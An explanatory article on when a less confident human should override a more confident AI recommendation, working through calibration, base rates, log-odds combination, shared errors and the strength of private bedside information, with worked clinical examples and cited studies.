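# When a less confident human should still override a more confident AI

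## What do confidence, calibration and overriding mean?

Doctors, loan officers and judges increasingly work with AI systems that recommend a decision but leave the final choice to a person. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the dominant way of using predictive AI alongside experts. One reason is that the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight where the stakes are high. Many of these systems estimate how likely their recommendation is to be correct, and people have their own sense of how sure they are. When the person and the AI disagree, going with the more confident of the two is often sensible, but it fails in some recognisable kinds of case. Identifying those cases requires knowing what each one's confidence means.

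Suppose an AI system reads a patient's records and estimates a 10% chance that he is ill, while a clinician examines him and estimates a 60% chance. The AI's answer is "healthy", with 90% confidence, and the clinician's answer is "ill", with 60% confidence. Should the clinician defer to the AI?

### The terms, counted in patients

Confidence here means the probability that a person or model assigns to their own answer being correct. When the only possible answers are "ill" and "healthy", it can easily be converted into a probability of illness and back. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) treats an output of 0.1 for "ill" as the label "healthy" with confidence 0.9. The two scales should be kept separate, because comparing confidence alone can hide the size of a disagreement. If an AI is 90% confident that a patient is healthy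 and a human is 60% confident that the patient is ill, the probabilities they give for illness are 10% and 60%.

The base rate is how common the illness is before anyone has looked at the patient. If 200 of the 1,000 people who come to the clinic in a year have the illness, the base rate is 20%. Expressed as odds, that is 200 ill to 800 healthy, or 1 to 4. The AI's 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and the clinician's 60% is odds of 3 to 2. The AI's estimate is below the base rate and the clinician's is above it, so the evidence has pushed them in opposite directions.

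Suppose the clinician sees 100 of these patients and records an answer for each before seeing the AI's. Her answers and the AI's are both standalone judgments, because each was made without the other. Say the two differ on 20 patients. Under the confidence-gap rule, she adopts the answer of the more confident party each time. If the AI is more confident on 15 of the 20, she adopts its answer for those 15 and keeps her own for the other 5. An override is a final human decision that departs from the AI's recommendation. If she looks at the AI's answers and still keeps her own for 8 of the 20 patients, she has overridden it 8 times. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, distinguish corrective overriding, where the human was right and the AI wrong, from detrimental overriding, where the AI was right and the human wrong. Perhaps 5 of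 her 8 overrides were corrective and 3 detrimental.

The rule of always taking the more confident opinion is older than its use with AI. *Does interaction matter?* recounts research on pairs of people in which the rule could beat either person alone, even if the two never spoke. Its technical name is maximum-confidence slating, and *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* applies it to experts' conflicting decisions.

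It helps to write down the standalone judgment first because a person who has already seen the AI's "90%" may no longer report the confidence she would have had without it. For this reason, *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) measured people's self-confidence on 40 tasks they did alone. If self-confidence drifts toward the AI's displayed number, it changes without any change in the person's ability.

### Calibration belongs to a group

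A forecaster is calibrated when its probabilities come true at the rate they state. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, use the weather: on the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains on 60% of them. In symbols, for every value v that the forecaster uses,

P(ill | forecast = v) = v.

When patients' risk estimates are calibrated, 10 in 100 people with an estimated risk of 10% have the illness or develop it (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019, *Calibration*). If the clinician is calibrated too, 60 of every 100 patients she rates at 60% are ill.

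Bad calibration can cause harm. Van Calster and colleagues compare two British models of heart risk that ranked patients by risk almost equally well. One was well calibrated, and the other overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the other would select 206.

Good calibration, on the other hand, doesn't guarantee that a prediction is useful for an individual patient. A model that gave all 1,000 of the clinic's patients a 20% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated, since 200 of them are ill, but it couldn't distinguish the ill from the healthy. Calibration is also an average over everyone who received the same number. Suppose the AI gives 100 patients a 10% chance of illness and 10 of them are ill. The AI is calibrated, but if 8 of those 10 are among 20 patients who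 share some item of medical history, the true rate for patients with that history is 40%. In a smaller subgroup the rate could even be 100%, since some ten patients account for all ten illnesses. A clinician who knows that the AI is calibrated when it is 90% confident a patient is healthy therefore still doesn't know how accurate it is for any particular small subgroup, and their patient always belongs to many of those.

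This is also why two calibrated forecasters can disagree without either being at fault. Gopalan and Hu give the example of one forecaster predicting a 60% chance of rain and another 30% for the same day. Each number is the share of days with rain in a different collection of days.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires a model to be calibrated within each of a large collection of subgroups as well as overall. That helps for the subgroups in the collection, but Van Calster and colleagues call calibration for every possible combination of patient characteristics "utopic". An overall figure can also hide large differences between medical specialties. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (2026), Boie, Reis and colleagues put 2,000 medical exam questions to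 each of six language models and measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The gap was about 4 percentage points in dermatology, the best specialty, and 14 in social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident.

### Where the numbers come from

AI systems can produce a figure like "90% confident" in quite different ways. A classifier, a model trained to sort cases into categories, computes a score between 0 and 1 for each category, and the interface shows a score of 0.9 as something like "90% confident". The calculation doesn't guarantee that the classifier is right in 90% of such cases, so someone has to compare the scores with outcomes and rescale them if they are off.

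A large language model's confidence can mean at least two things: the probability it assigns to each word or word-piece it produces, or its answer when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can be well calibrated on one and badly calibrated on the other. Users see only the text, so in practice they rely on the stated number. Boie and colleagues got this number by showing the model its own answer in a second prompt and asking for a score from 0 to 100.

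How closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy depends heavily on the model and the task. In the Boie study, the average gap between the two was 6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and nearly 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 came second of the six models in accuracy but fifth in calibration. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* reports a much larger gap, in a setting close to the running case. Under neutral conditions, the models' stated confidence averaged 89.6%, but they were right 58.8% of the time. A clinician who took that confidence at face value would overestimate the models' accuracy by about 30 points.

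ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models, all since superseded, for an answer and a probability on 200 four-option questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Random guessing with an honest "25%" scores 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103 and the worst 0.367, so its confidence was worse than an admission of ignorance. The one human who took the test, a volunteer with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. That is a sample of one, but it does at least show that a person can be less accurate than the leading models and about as well calibrated. Developers seldom publish the figure that would settle the matter for a given model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the technical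 reports for nine recent model families and found calibration in none of them.

The clinician's 60% is a self-report. Researchers usually ask people to give an answer and then rate their confidence in it. They can score these ratings just as they score a model's, as *Are You Really Sure?* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2024) does. People's confidence is not an especially good guide to their accuracy. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work that found no consistent link between the two among clinicians. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence across seven cases ranged only from 6.1 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. Any one clinician's confidence is also harder to check than a model's, because a hospital can compare the model's scores with thousands of outcomes, whereas she may say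 "60% ill" only a few dozen times a year.

### Three questions about one disagreement

Even when both confidence numbers are trustworthy, people can easily answer the wrong question. They confuse who is more accurate on average, who is more confident about this patient, and who is more likely to be right about this patient given that the human and the AI disagree.

An AI's average accuracy is based mostly on cases where the human and the AI agreed. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, which range from skin cancer to fake news, the AI was right 77% of the time. It disagreed with the human and was right in about 21% of all cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. When they disagreed, therefore, the AI was right about 62% of the time, which still favours the AI, but by much less than its average accuracy suggests.

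The same calculation works for other studies. Campagner and colleagues give counts for seven clinical studies, and in all seven the clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared panels of three human raters with a language model on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe.

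| Task | Human right | AI right | AI right, where only one of them was |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee scans (Campagner and colleagues) | 76% | 80% | 56% |
| Heart tracings (Campagner and colleagues) | 59% | 70% | 68% |
| Colorectal lesions (Campagner and colleagues) | 77% | 73% | 42% |
| AI-safety questions (Shi and colleagues) | 62.5% | 65.3% | 55% |

The drop is steep for knee scans and negligible for heart tracings (both of those studies used a simulated AI; the colorectal one used a real tool). In every row the more accurate party is also right in most of the disagreements. This is because cases where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two track records, so the difference in accuracy comes entirely from cases where only one of them was right. If the clinician knew only that she and the AI disagreed, her best choice would be to side with whichever had the better track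 record. But she also knows which patient it is, what each party's number was and what she saw in the examination.

Confidence has an advantage over a track record because it concerns the patient at hand. But each party states its confidence without regard to the other's. Shi and colleagues tested three ways of choosing between the human answer and the AI's, including the confidence-gap rule with calibrated confidences. Even when they used the best of the three in each of 260 set-ups, the result averaged 0.3 percentage points below using the better single source throughout.

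Whether a clinician should override the AI depends on the chance of illness given both her estimate and the AI's. Imagine 1,000 patients whom the AI puts at 10%, of whom 100 are ill. For 40 of the 1,000, the clinician, judging alone, put the chance of illness at 60%. If 8 of those 40 are ill, she should defer to the AI, and if 26 are ill, she should override it, at least when the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. The AI is perfectly calibrated in both cases. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show more generally that a model can be calibrated on average over all levels of human confidence but miscalibrated within one of them.

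Campagner and colleagues turn this into a test that a hospital could run on its own records. Among the cases where the final decision followed the human against the AI, the AI should have been wrong more often than right:

P(AI wrong | final decision follows the human against the AI) > 1/2.

In the knee study, the radiologists kept their own answer 440 times when the AI disagreed. The AI was wrong in 202 of those cases (46%), so they would have done slightly better by accepting its answer every time. The endoscopists looking for colorectal lesions kept their own answer against the AI's 1,205 times, and the AI was wrong in 954 of those cases (79%).

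The confidence-gap rule compares 90 with 60 instead of using that count of 40 patients. The comparison and the count can lead to opposite conclusions when the clinician has private information (anything with predictive value that the model does not use), when both judgments rely on the same evidence, when conditions have changed since the model was built, or when missing an illness does far more harm than a false alarm.

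## When is it right to follow whoever is more confident?

A hospital that has never counted those 40 patients can sometimes still work out the answer if the AI and the clinician are both calibrated and their evidence is independent given the true outcome. This independence means that among patients who are ill, knowing the AI's probability doesn't help predict the clinician's conclusion, and the same is true among healthy patients. An AI that reads blood results and a clinician who listens to the chest might come close to this. The hospital can then calculate the chance of illness from their two probabilities and the base rate, and the more confident party is often the one to follow.

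### Combining the two numbers

Evidence changes odds by multiplying them. The multiplier is the likelihood ratio: how many times more often a piece of evidence appears among the ill than among the healthy. The AI's odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of its evidence, and the clinician's odds are the base-rate odds times the likelihood ratio of hers. If the evidence is independent given the outcome, the two ratios multiply:

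combined odds = base-rate odds × AI's likelihood ratio × clinician's likelihood ratio.

Each ratio equals that party's odds divided by the base-rate odds. Substituting gives

combined odds = AI odds × human odds ÷ base-rate odds,

or, in logarithms,

combined log-odds = human log-odds + AI log-odds − base-rate log-odds.

The subtraction is needed because each party has already allowed for how common the illness is, so adding their log-odds would count it twice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) uses an equivalent formula for a person who combines evidence perfectly. The formula multiplies the AI's odds by the likelihood ratio of what the person privately knows.

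When half of all patients are ill, the base-rate odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the combined log-odds are the sum of the human's and the AI's. If the two have opposite signs, the sum takes the sign of the one further from zero, which belongs to the more confident party. The confidence-gap rule is then the best rule for choosing between "ill" and "healthy". In the running case, the AI's odds of 1 to 9 and the clinician's odds of 3 to 2 multiply to 1 to 6, a 14% chance of illness. Her opinion has raised the chance from 10% to 14%, but "healthy" is still much more likely to be right.

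### The base rate can reverse the answer

The same 10% and 60% give quite different results with other base rates. In the table, a likelihood ratio below 1 is evidence against illness and a ratio above 1 is evidence for it.

| Base rate | AI's likelihood ratio | Clinician's likelihood ratio | Combined chance of illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.11 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 6 | 40% |
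| 1 in 7 | 0.67 | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 1 | 13.5 | 60% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 28.5 | 76% |

In a clinic where 20% of patients are ill, it is still right to follow the AI, because only about 16 of the 40 patients would be ill. The break-even point is a base rate of 1 in 7, where the base-rate odds (1 to 6) equal the AI's odds multiplied by the clinician's. If the illness is rarer than that, it is right to follow the less confident clinician.

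Only 5% of patients are ill, so anyone could call a random patient healthy with 95% confidence before doing a single test. The AI is only 90% confident that this patient is healthy. Its 10% estimate of illness is twice the base rate, so its evidence points towards illness. The clinician's estimate is 60%, so her evidence points the same way and is much stronger. They give different answers only because 10% and 60% fall on opposite sides of 50%.

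Counting patients gives the same result. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. The AI gives 1,000 of them a 10% chance of being ill, and 100 of those are ill. The clinician gives 250 of the 10,000 a 60% chance, and 150 of those are ill, so her 250 include 30% of all ill patients and about 1% of healthy ones. If the evidence is independent, the same shares apply within the AI's group of 1,000. She will then give a 60% chance to 30 of its 100 ill patients and 9 or 10 of its 900 healthy ones, so roughly three in four of those she rates at 60% in this group are ill.

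The AI and the clinician can agree and still both give the less likely answer. If each put the chance of illness at 20% in this clinic, both would answer "healthy", but the combined chance of illness would be 54%.

All of this assumes that the clinician's 60% already accounts for how rare the illness is. Suppose she ignored the base rate and got 60% only from findings that are 1.5 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones. With a 5% base rate, those findings on their own justify a probability of about 7%. Combined with the AI's 10%, they give 14%, and she should defer. A clinician who wants to override the AI because the illness is rare should first check that her estimates are calibrated.

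The same distinction explains some advice that seems to conflict with this. Campagner and colleagues note that when an illness is rare, requiring both the clinician and the AI to answer "ill" may be more accurate than relying on the clinician alone, because it reduces false alarms. They analyse yes-or-no answers with fixed error rates, so when the illness is rarer, a larger share of "ill" answers are false alarms. But if a calibrated clinician is 60% confident that a patient is ill, she needed stronger evidence to reach that confidence when the illness is rarer.

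### Choosing the more confident of two people

Much of the evidence for choosing by confidence comes from pairs of people. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked 38 people, working alone, to judge which of two displays contained an odd item and to rate their confidence from 50% to 100%. He then matched people of similar accuracy into 19 pairs, who never interacted, and took the more confident member's answer each time. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, compared with 67.8% for the better member of each pair, and the rule beat the better member in 18 of the 19 pairs. Adding a third person raised accuracy to 71.9%. Questions about the areas and populations of European countries showed the same pattern.

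The rule suits tasks like these because neither answer is much more likely than the other in advance. Koriat also rescaled everyone's confidence to the same average and spread, so that habitually confident people wouldn't win every disagreement. The result also held without this step.

The rule backfired on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat's data included many pairs of lines and shapes where most people misjudged which was larger. On those, the more confident member of a two-person group was right only 19.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the better member. Taking the *less* confident answer did best, at 31.9%. His explanation is that people draw on a shared pool of cues and feel confident when the cues that come to mind agree, so their confidence tracks how popular an answer is. Popular answers are usually, but not always, true. For example, when two people disagree about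 whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra, the more confident one is more likely to be wrong.

Medicine has questions like these too. *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* looks at experts who diagnosed the same case twice, months apart, and contradicted themselves. It predicts that choosing the more confident of an expert's two diagnoses will improve accuracy on "kind" cases, which most experts get right, and reduce it on "wicked" cases, which most get wrong.

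A clinician's confidence may also predict her accuracy in one setting but not in another. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, more confident general practitioners were more often right about written cases, but there was no such link when they saw actors playing patients. If that holds more widely, a clinician's record on written test cases is a poor guide to how much to trust her when she says she is 60% confident after a real consultation.

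### Weighing the two confidences

When one party's confidence is more trustworthy than the other's, researchers can use past cases to learn how much weight to give each. An influential early example is *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), which combined 28,997 judgments from 145 people with the output of five image classifiers, all now old. The people sorted noisy images into 16 categories and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. On the noisiest images, combining only the human and machine answers gave the right result 67.4% of the time. Adding human confidence raised this to 70.1%, adding machine confidence instead raised it to 73.8%, and adding both raised it to 74.8%. The machines' scores probably helped more because they covered all 16 categories, whereas each person gave a single rating per image.

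In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, logistic regression, which multiplies each party's answer by its confidence and by a weight, then adds up the results. This is much like the log-odds sum above, except that the method learns the weights from past cases.

In the main test by Yáñez and colleagues, neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models had to tell the real summary of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human improved every team of models. When the researchers removed the confidence ratings and kept only the answers, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one.

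Their second test used the noisy images from the Steyvers study, where removing confidence made no difference to human-machine teams. The classifiers had given high scores to almost everything, so their confidence contained little information for this method. Steyvers and colleagues had found a clear benefit from confidence on the same images, so the method of combining matters as well as the data.

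Yáñez and colleagues also chose models and questions so that people wouldn't be far behind the AI, since, as they point out, an AI that is never wrong doesn't need human teammates.

### Asking a person only when the AI is unsure

An organisation can also divide the work without using human confidence. It accepts the AI's answer whenever the AI's confidence is above a threshold, and gives the remaining cases to people. This works if people's accuracy falls less than the AI's on the cases that are hard for the AI.

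Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the chatbot Gemini. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of crowd workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Giving the workers just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, though a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

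Agarwal and colleagues arrived at a similar policy in a fact-checking experiment with GPT-4o. They first gave 1,501 people 30 statements each, with the AI's calibrated probability that each statement was true. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had copied the AI. When it was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, while the AI could only guess. In a second experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's estimate. Decisions under this policy were right 74.9% of the time, against 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimate and decided every case. Hiding the AI's estimate in the uncertain cases made almost no difference (74.7%).

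People who combined evidence by the log-odds formula would never do worse than the AI whose estimate they had just seen. Agarwal and colleagues attribute people's failure to meet this standard almost entirely to overconfidence in their own information, whereas an earlier experiment with radiologists suggested the cause was too little confidence in the AI. Of the statements that participants rated as definitely false, 29% were true. The confidence-gap rule favors someone who claims to be 100% sure over any AI estimate short of certainty, so applying it to people's raw confidence would have kept many of these errors.

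The gain from following whoever is more confident nearly disappears when the AI is much more accurate than the humans. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken, with members of the public on 952 questions ranging from science to spotting deception. The AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the human raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. One of the two best rules used the human answer only when the AI's calibrated confidence was below both a threshold and the human's confidence. It reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

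The humans were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect way of choosing between them could have raised accuracy by that much over the AI alone. But confidence could not identify those questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

The AI's 90% confidence in the running case is far above the thresholds in both fact-checking studies, so under either policy, "healthy" would have stood without anyone asking the clinician. But those thresholds come from crowd workers checking facts that anyone can look up, and are a poor guide to cases where a clinician has examined the patient herself.

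### When both make the same mistakes

The log-odds formula counts each party's evidence in full. If the AI and the clinician both relied on the same blurred scan, the formula counts that scan twice, and the less confident party can be right even when both are calibrated. Campagner and colleagues describe independence as an idealised setting in which neither party sees the other's answer. But answering separately is not enough to make them independent, because the same tumours are hard for both of them to see.

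Shared errors also limit what any method of choosing can achieve. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, use a standard formula for how often both parties are wrong. If their error rates are *e* and *f*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

P(both wrong) = ef + ρ√(e(1 − e)f(1 − f)).

Suppose the human and the AI are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 4% of cases, so someone who always picked the right one would reach 96% accuracy. That maximum falls to 89.6% with a correlation of 0.4, and to 83.2% with a correlation of 0.8, barely better than either alone.

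Guo and colleagues go further and claim that above a critical correlation, no rule based on the two answers and confidences can beat the better party. That claim is unsafe to rely on because their formula for the critical value is an approximation for parties who do little better than chance. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1, and they give the value as 0.8 in their text.

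The model of Steyvers and colleagues gives a more reliable sense of scale. For two equally able parties, the combined signal is √(2/(1 + ρ)) times as strong as one party's alone, where ρ is now the correlation between their underlying scores once the true answer is fixed. They estimated ρ at about 0.4 between a person and a machine and 0.7 between two people. A second opinion therefore strengthens a person's signal by about 20% if it comes from a machine and 8% if it comes from another person. Koriat found a similar effect when comparing two people with one person answering twice, a week apart. On questions that most people got right, the more confident of two people was correct more often than the less confident one, by 6.6 percentage points, and their answers were almost uncorrelated. When one person answered twice, the difference was 2.7 points and the correlation was 0.63.

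Newer language models can share many errors with people. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 models and found an error correlation of 0.96 on questions about future events. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have thought it unlikely, whatever evidence each one used. The correlation was only 0.22 for predictions of the results of 43 social science survey experiments.

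Byun and Wilder prove that someone who knows exactly how human forecasts, AI forecasts and outcomes are related can benefit from any AI forecast that adds information. Someone who is unsure how good the AI is needs a safety margin, and the more errors the human and AI share, the less improvement is guaranteed. With a cautious method like this, adding the AI's forecasts did not improve predictions of future events, but it cut the squared error on the survey experiments by 2.7%. The researchers then instructed the model to reason as a contrarian. Its own forecasts of the survey experiments became less accurate, but the correlation between its errors and the humans' errors fell to −0.34, and adding its forecasts to the human ones cut the squared error by 6.5%.

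## How strong must private information be to overturn the AI?

In his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example of a person predicting better than a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a table of past frequencies gives a 90% chance that he will go this Friday. But he has a broken leg, and anyone who knows that should put the chance near zero. A rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out is now called a broken-leg case.

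Meehl mostly argued the other way in his book. He held that statistical prediction would never do worse than clinicians, and later evidence has largely supported him. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, cites a review of 136 comparisons in which formulas were clearly better in 46%, roughly level in 48%, and clearly worse in under 6%. Recht attributes this to how Meehl posed the question, which gave the person and the formula the same data and scored both on their average results. On those terms, a good statistical rule computes the best possible answer, which is whatever was most often right in past cases with the same data.

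The broken leg falls outside this comparison because the table doesn't include it. Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such things, but he wanted their guesses scored like any others because people may also see exceptions that aren't there.

### A useful fact need not be decisive

A fact like a broken leg is nearly decisive by itself. Most of what a clinician notices at the bedside is much weaker evidence, but it can still be enough to overturn a confident AI's judgment.

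Suppose the AI receives identical records for 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It gives each patient a 10% chance of illness, so it is calibrated. Now suppose 100 of the 1,000 show a sign at the bedside that nobody has entered in the record, and 60 of those 100 are ill.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total | Chance of illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign present | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Sign absent | 40 | 860 | 900 | 4.4% |
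| All patients | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

A clinician who knows the record and also sees the sign should say "ill" with 60% confidence. The AI's 10% is right on average over all 1,000 patients, but the right figure for the 100 with the sign is 60%, so she should override the AI despite being less confident. If she applied the confidence-gap rule, she would defer to the AI on all 100 and miss 60 ill patients. Overriding the AI on all 100 would give 40 false alarms but raise the share of correct answers across the 1,000 from 90% to 92%.

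Her 60% should replace the AI's 10% because it already takes into account everything the AI based its 10% on. The log-odds formula, which gave 40% for these two estimates with a base rate of 20%, doesn't apply here because it would count the record twice.

She can start from the AI's 10% and adjust it for the one fact she has that the AI lacks, so she doesn't have to be as good as the AI at reading records.

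### The threshold

The size of that adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio of the sign. It appears in 60 of the 100 ill patients (60%) and 40 of the 900 healthy ones (4.4%), so it is 13.5 times as common among the ill. The AI's odds of illness are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 13.5 gives 13.5 to 9, or 3 to 2, which is the clinician's 60%. In general,

updated odds of illness = AI's odds of illness × likelihood ratio of the private fact,

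where the likelihood ratio comes from cases that look alike to the model. "Ill" becomes the likelier answer when the updated odds exceed 1. If the AI says "healthy" with confidence *c*, that requires

likelihood ratio > *c* / (1 − *c*).

The right-hand side is the AI's odds of being correct. At 90% confidence the odds are 9, so a sign with a ratio of 13.5 is strong enough to overturn the AI. At 99% confidence the odds are 99, and the same sign is much too weak, since it raises the chance of illness only from 1% to 12%.

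| AI's confidence | Likelihood ratio needed | Most cases that can be worth overriding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 1.5 | 80% |
| 80% | 4 | 40% |
| 90% | 9 | 20% |
| 95% | 19 | 10% |
| 99% | 99 | 2% |

The last column follows from calibration alone. When the AI is 90% confident, only 100 of the 1,000 patients are ill, so a clinician who overrides it on more than 200 patients must be wrong more often than right, whatever she knows. All these figures treat a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If missing an illness is worse, weaker evidence can justify an override.

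The broken leg in Meehl's example is far stronger evidence than the threshold requires. To lower the probability that Glotz goes out from 90% to 1%, a broken leg would have to be 891 times as common on Fridays when he stays at home as on Fridays when he goes out. A ratio just over 9 would have been enough to make staying at home more likely.

A real fact with a high likelihood ratio can still be too weak to overturn the AI if the initial odds are low enough. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, studied 3,369 children in Flanders whose doctors had assessed them as not seriously ill. The doctors also noted whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. Six of the children later went into hospital with a serious infection. Doctors had noted the feeling for two of those six and for 44 of the other 3,363, which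 gives a likelihood ratio of 25.5. If an AI had put the chance of illness at 10%, that ratio would raise it to 74%. But the initial odds here were about 560 to 1 against a serious infection, so the feeling raised the chance from 0.2% to only about 4%.

The estimate is based on just six infected children, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 82, and even 82 would not make serious infection more likely than not. Van den Bruel and colleagues still advise a doctor who has the feeling to examine the child fully and consult a more experienced colleague. That is reasonable because a 4% chance of serious infection can justify a second look, though not a diagnosis.

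### The sign must separate cases that look alike to the model

Textbooks usually give a sign's likelihood ratio for patients in general. A clinician deciding whether to override the AI needs to know how well the sign separates the ill from the healthy among patients to whom the AI would give the same estimate for the same reasons.

The two ratios can be very different. Suppose a cough is 13.5 times as common in ill patients as in healthy ones across the whole clinic, but the AI already uses a box for it in the record. If that box is ticked for all 1,000 patients with identical records, then all of them have a cough, whether ill or healthy. Within that group the ratio is exactly 1, so the cough is no reason to move from 10%.

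More often the record contains part of what the clinician sees. It might have no entry for breathlessness but include a low oxygen reading, which often accompanies it. If 60 of the 100 ill patients are visibly breathless, but so are 300 of the 900 healthy ones, the ratio among these patients is 1.8. A breathless patient then has a 60 in 360, or 17%, chance of being ill. A clinician who applied the clinic-wide ratio of 13.5 would estimate 60% and wrongly override the AI.

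A larger study of gut feeling suggests that the record may already contain much of a clinician's impression. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who came to English general practices with coughs and chest infections. Clinicians had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of them. Those children had 2.47 times the odds of a hospital admission within 30 days compared with the rest. After the researchers adjusted for seven other factors, including wheezing, high temperature and a chest that draws in with each breath, the ratio fell to 1.11, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

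Adding the feeling to a model with those seven factors would therefore have improved it little. The result isn't conclusive, because only 78 children went into hospital and the data are compatible with a figure as high as 1.89. The English clinicians also reported the feeling far more freely than the Flemish doctors, who had it for roughly 3% of the children they saw. The setting matters too. *Value of parental concern and clinician’s gut feeling* found that the feeling was of limited use for predicting serious bacterial infections in feverish children, especially when it came from junior doctors.

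### What people know that models do not

Researchers call relevant facts that a model lacks "unobservables". *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples from direct observation. A physician can see a change in a patient's emotional state. Teachers whose software flagged struggling pupils compared its alerts with the pupils' body language and what the pupils said about their difficulties, and sometimes decided that the alert was irrelevant. In the Flemish study, one of the strongest influences on a doctor's gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was unlike any the child had had before, a comparison that few records would contain.

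Other facts are private because they are too new or are stored where the model can't access them. Child protection services in one Colorado county used an algorithm that scored children from 1 to 20 on their risk of going into foster care within two years. It relied mainly on the family's past contact with the services. It did not use the phone call that had just come in, because the text of new reports never reached the state servers where the algorithm ran. The social workers heard a full account of the call before they looked up the score.

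*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes how the workers' training dealt with this gap. A child with no history might get a low score, but state law requires an investigation if the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse. A child with a long history might get a high score even though the new report describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

Grimon and Mills also ran a randomised trial with 4,681 children. When workers could see the score, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the workers investigated no more families overall. The trial shows that the score helped people who had information of their own. It didn't directly measure how much that information added, because legal and practical obstacles ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimated that comparison statistically and concluded that workers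 with the score probably did better than the algorithm would have done without them.

Retailers similarly let managers override pricing and stocking software because the managers may know about local conditions. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* tested this at a seller of car parts. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall but increased it for products whose sales were still growing. One likely reason is that newer products have short sales histories, so the software has less data and a merchant's knowledge can add more. For mature products, merchants may have been reacting to information already in the sales figures. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* (2024), a study of a pharmacy chain that let store managers set prices, likewise warns that managers' biases can undermine the theoretical benefit of local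 knowledge.

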